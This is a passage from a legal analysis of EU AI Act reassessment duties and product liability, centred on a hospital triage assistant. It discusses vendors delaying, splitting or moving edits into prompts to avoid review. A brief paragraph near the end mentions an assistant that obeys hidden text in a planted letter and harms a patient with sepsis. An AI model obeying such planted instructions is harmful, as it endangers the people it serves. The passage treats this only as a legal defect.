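The provider chooses how broadly to define its system's purpose and the scope of the original assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it determines who bears the burden of later reassessments. If the triage vendor's documentation gave the assistant's purpose only as "support for prioritising patients", the assistant could later rank children, or people waiting for surgery, without a change to that purpose.

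Declaring a broad purpose should cost the vendor more at the start, because it has to show that the assistant is safe for everyone the purpose covers. An outside assessor can insist on evidence about children. Under internal control, the vendor decides whether its own evidence is sufficient, and an authority might not look at the file until after an accident.

Expensive reviews also encourage vendors to leave known faults unfixed. Schnurr warns against a reading of the Act that discourages providers and deployers from improving their systems for fear of new compliance duties. A milder effect is that vendors delay fixes to bundle them. If the vendor releases its edits together every three months, it needs four reviews a year instead of twelve, which saves €140,000 at the lower fee.

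Patients bear the cost of the delay. Suppose each of the 40 hospitals sees 100 serious cases a month, and an edit that is ready in early January would cut the share that the assistant underrates from 8% to 6%. The edit would help

0.02 × 40 × 100 = 80

patients a month. If the vendor holds it until the end of March, about 240 patients wait longer than they should have. The duty to take corrective action limits this behaviour only when the assistant no longer complies with the law. A vendor whose documentation promises an underrating rate below 10% has no such duty at 8%.

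A strict rule for retraining and a lenient one for prompts would also encourage vendors to make their changes in prompts, which is the avoidance problem that Yew and colleagues describe. If only retraining required reassessment by a notified body, a vendor could save between €17,500 and €52,500 in fees each time it achieved the same result by adding a sentence to the prompt.

### Small edits that add up

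A threshold for individual edits lets a vendor avoid review by dividing a large change into small ones. Suppose the vendor must seek a review when an edit raises the share of minor cases the assistant overrates by at least three percentage points. Over a year, it makes twelve edits that each add one point. None reaches the threshold, but together they raise the share from 12% to 24%. This could also happen unplanned, if the vendor made each edit in response to complaints about missed cases.

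Schnurr offers his periodic check on cumulative change as a backstop against this. The check would compare the current system with the one that passed the original assessment, so the twelve edits together would count as a rise of 12 points.

The drawback is that a vendor whose edits were all harmless would still have to show that they were at every review. A yearly check by a notified body might cost about €17,500, half of what the vendor would pay for the two reviews outside its plan.

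With annual reviews, a problem that began in February might not be found until December, after ten months of faulty rankings. The review's result might also be hard to act on. If the vendor made eight of the edits and the hospital made four in its own part of the system prompt, it would be unclear under Article 25 whether the vendor or the hospital had modified the system.

A cheaper version would separate measurement from assessment. The vendor would run its fixed test cases every month and compare the results with the original ones. It would need a formal review only if the total change passed a limit. This would work for stored notes too. The authorities would have to trust the vendor's tests or inspect them occasionally.

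### Product liability

An injured patient may want compensation, whoever has to reassess the assistant. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

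The directive uses product safety law's threshold for a substantial modification where one exists. For the triage assistant, that threshold should come from the AI Act or device law. Where safety law has no threshold, the directive applies a test much like the *Blue Guide*'s, which requires both an unforeseen change to the product and a new or greater hazard.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. They can escape liability if the defect is in a part that the modification did not affect.

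The law would be more predictable if every new provider were also the new manufacturer, as Hacker and Holweg propose for models. But the directive's condition about control could separate the two roles at the hospital. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A vendor that built a document store and invited hospitals to fill it has arguably consented to their adding new protocols. The hospital could then be the provider under Article 25 while the vendor remained the liable manufacturer.

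Continued learning shows most clearly why liability does not depend on reassessment. The directive has no exemption like the AI Act's for learning that the provider determined in advance. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

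Suppose an elderly man arrives after a minor fall with a slow bleed inside his skull. The assistant ranks him low because of three months of stored notes, and he suffers brain damage. The vendor may have described the memory in its original assessment and kept the assistant within every limit, so nobody had to reassess it. The man can still argue that a triage product should not learn to overlook patients like him. Whether reading stored notes counts as learning matters less for his claim than under the AI Act, because a court can consider the product's design either way.

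A claim over the planted letter does not depend on a modification either. The woman with sepsis can claim that an assistant which obeys hidden text is defective. If she succeeds, the letter writer's part in her injury does not reduce what the vendor owes her, although the vendor could try to recover the money from the writer.

These rules counter some of the incentives that reassessment creates. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect results from software under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A vendor that freezes its assistant to avoid notified-body fees may therefore have to pay compensation instead. Defining the assistant's purpose broadly also becomes riskier, because people may reasonably expect it to be safe in every use the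 vendor has advertised.

Poor records also put the vendor at a disadvantage in court. Once the patient presents a plausible claim, a judge can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor does not comply, the judge must presume that the product was defective. The vendor can try to rebut the presumption, but that will be difficult if it has overwritten the notes.

The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on sale, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. This gives vendors another reason to deny that an edit was substantial, because admitting it would extend their liability in addition to the cost of a new assessment.

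Liability cannot replace reassessment, because it applies only after harm has occurred and only to certain kinds of harm. The directive covers death, physical or psychological injury, property damage and data loss, but discrimination alone does not give anyone a claim. In Schnurr's retailer example, applicants who drop off a shortlist because they took time off to care for children would get no compensation under the directive, even if a changed setting had caused their rejection.
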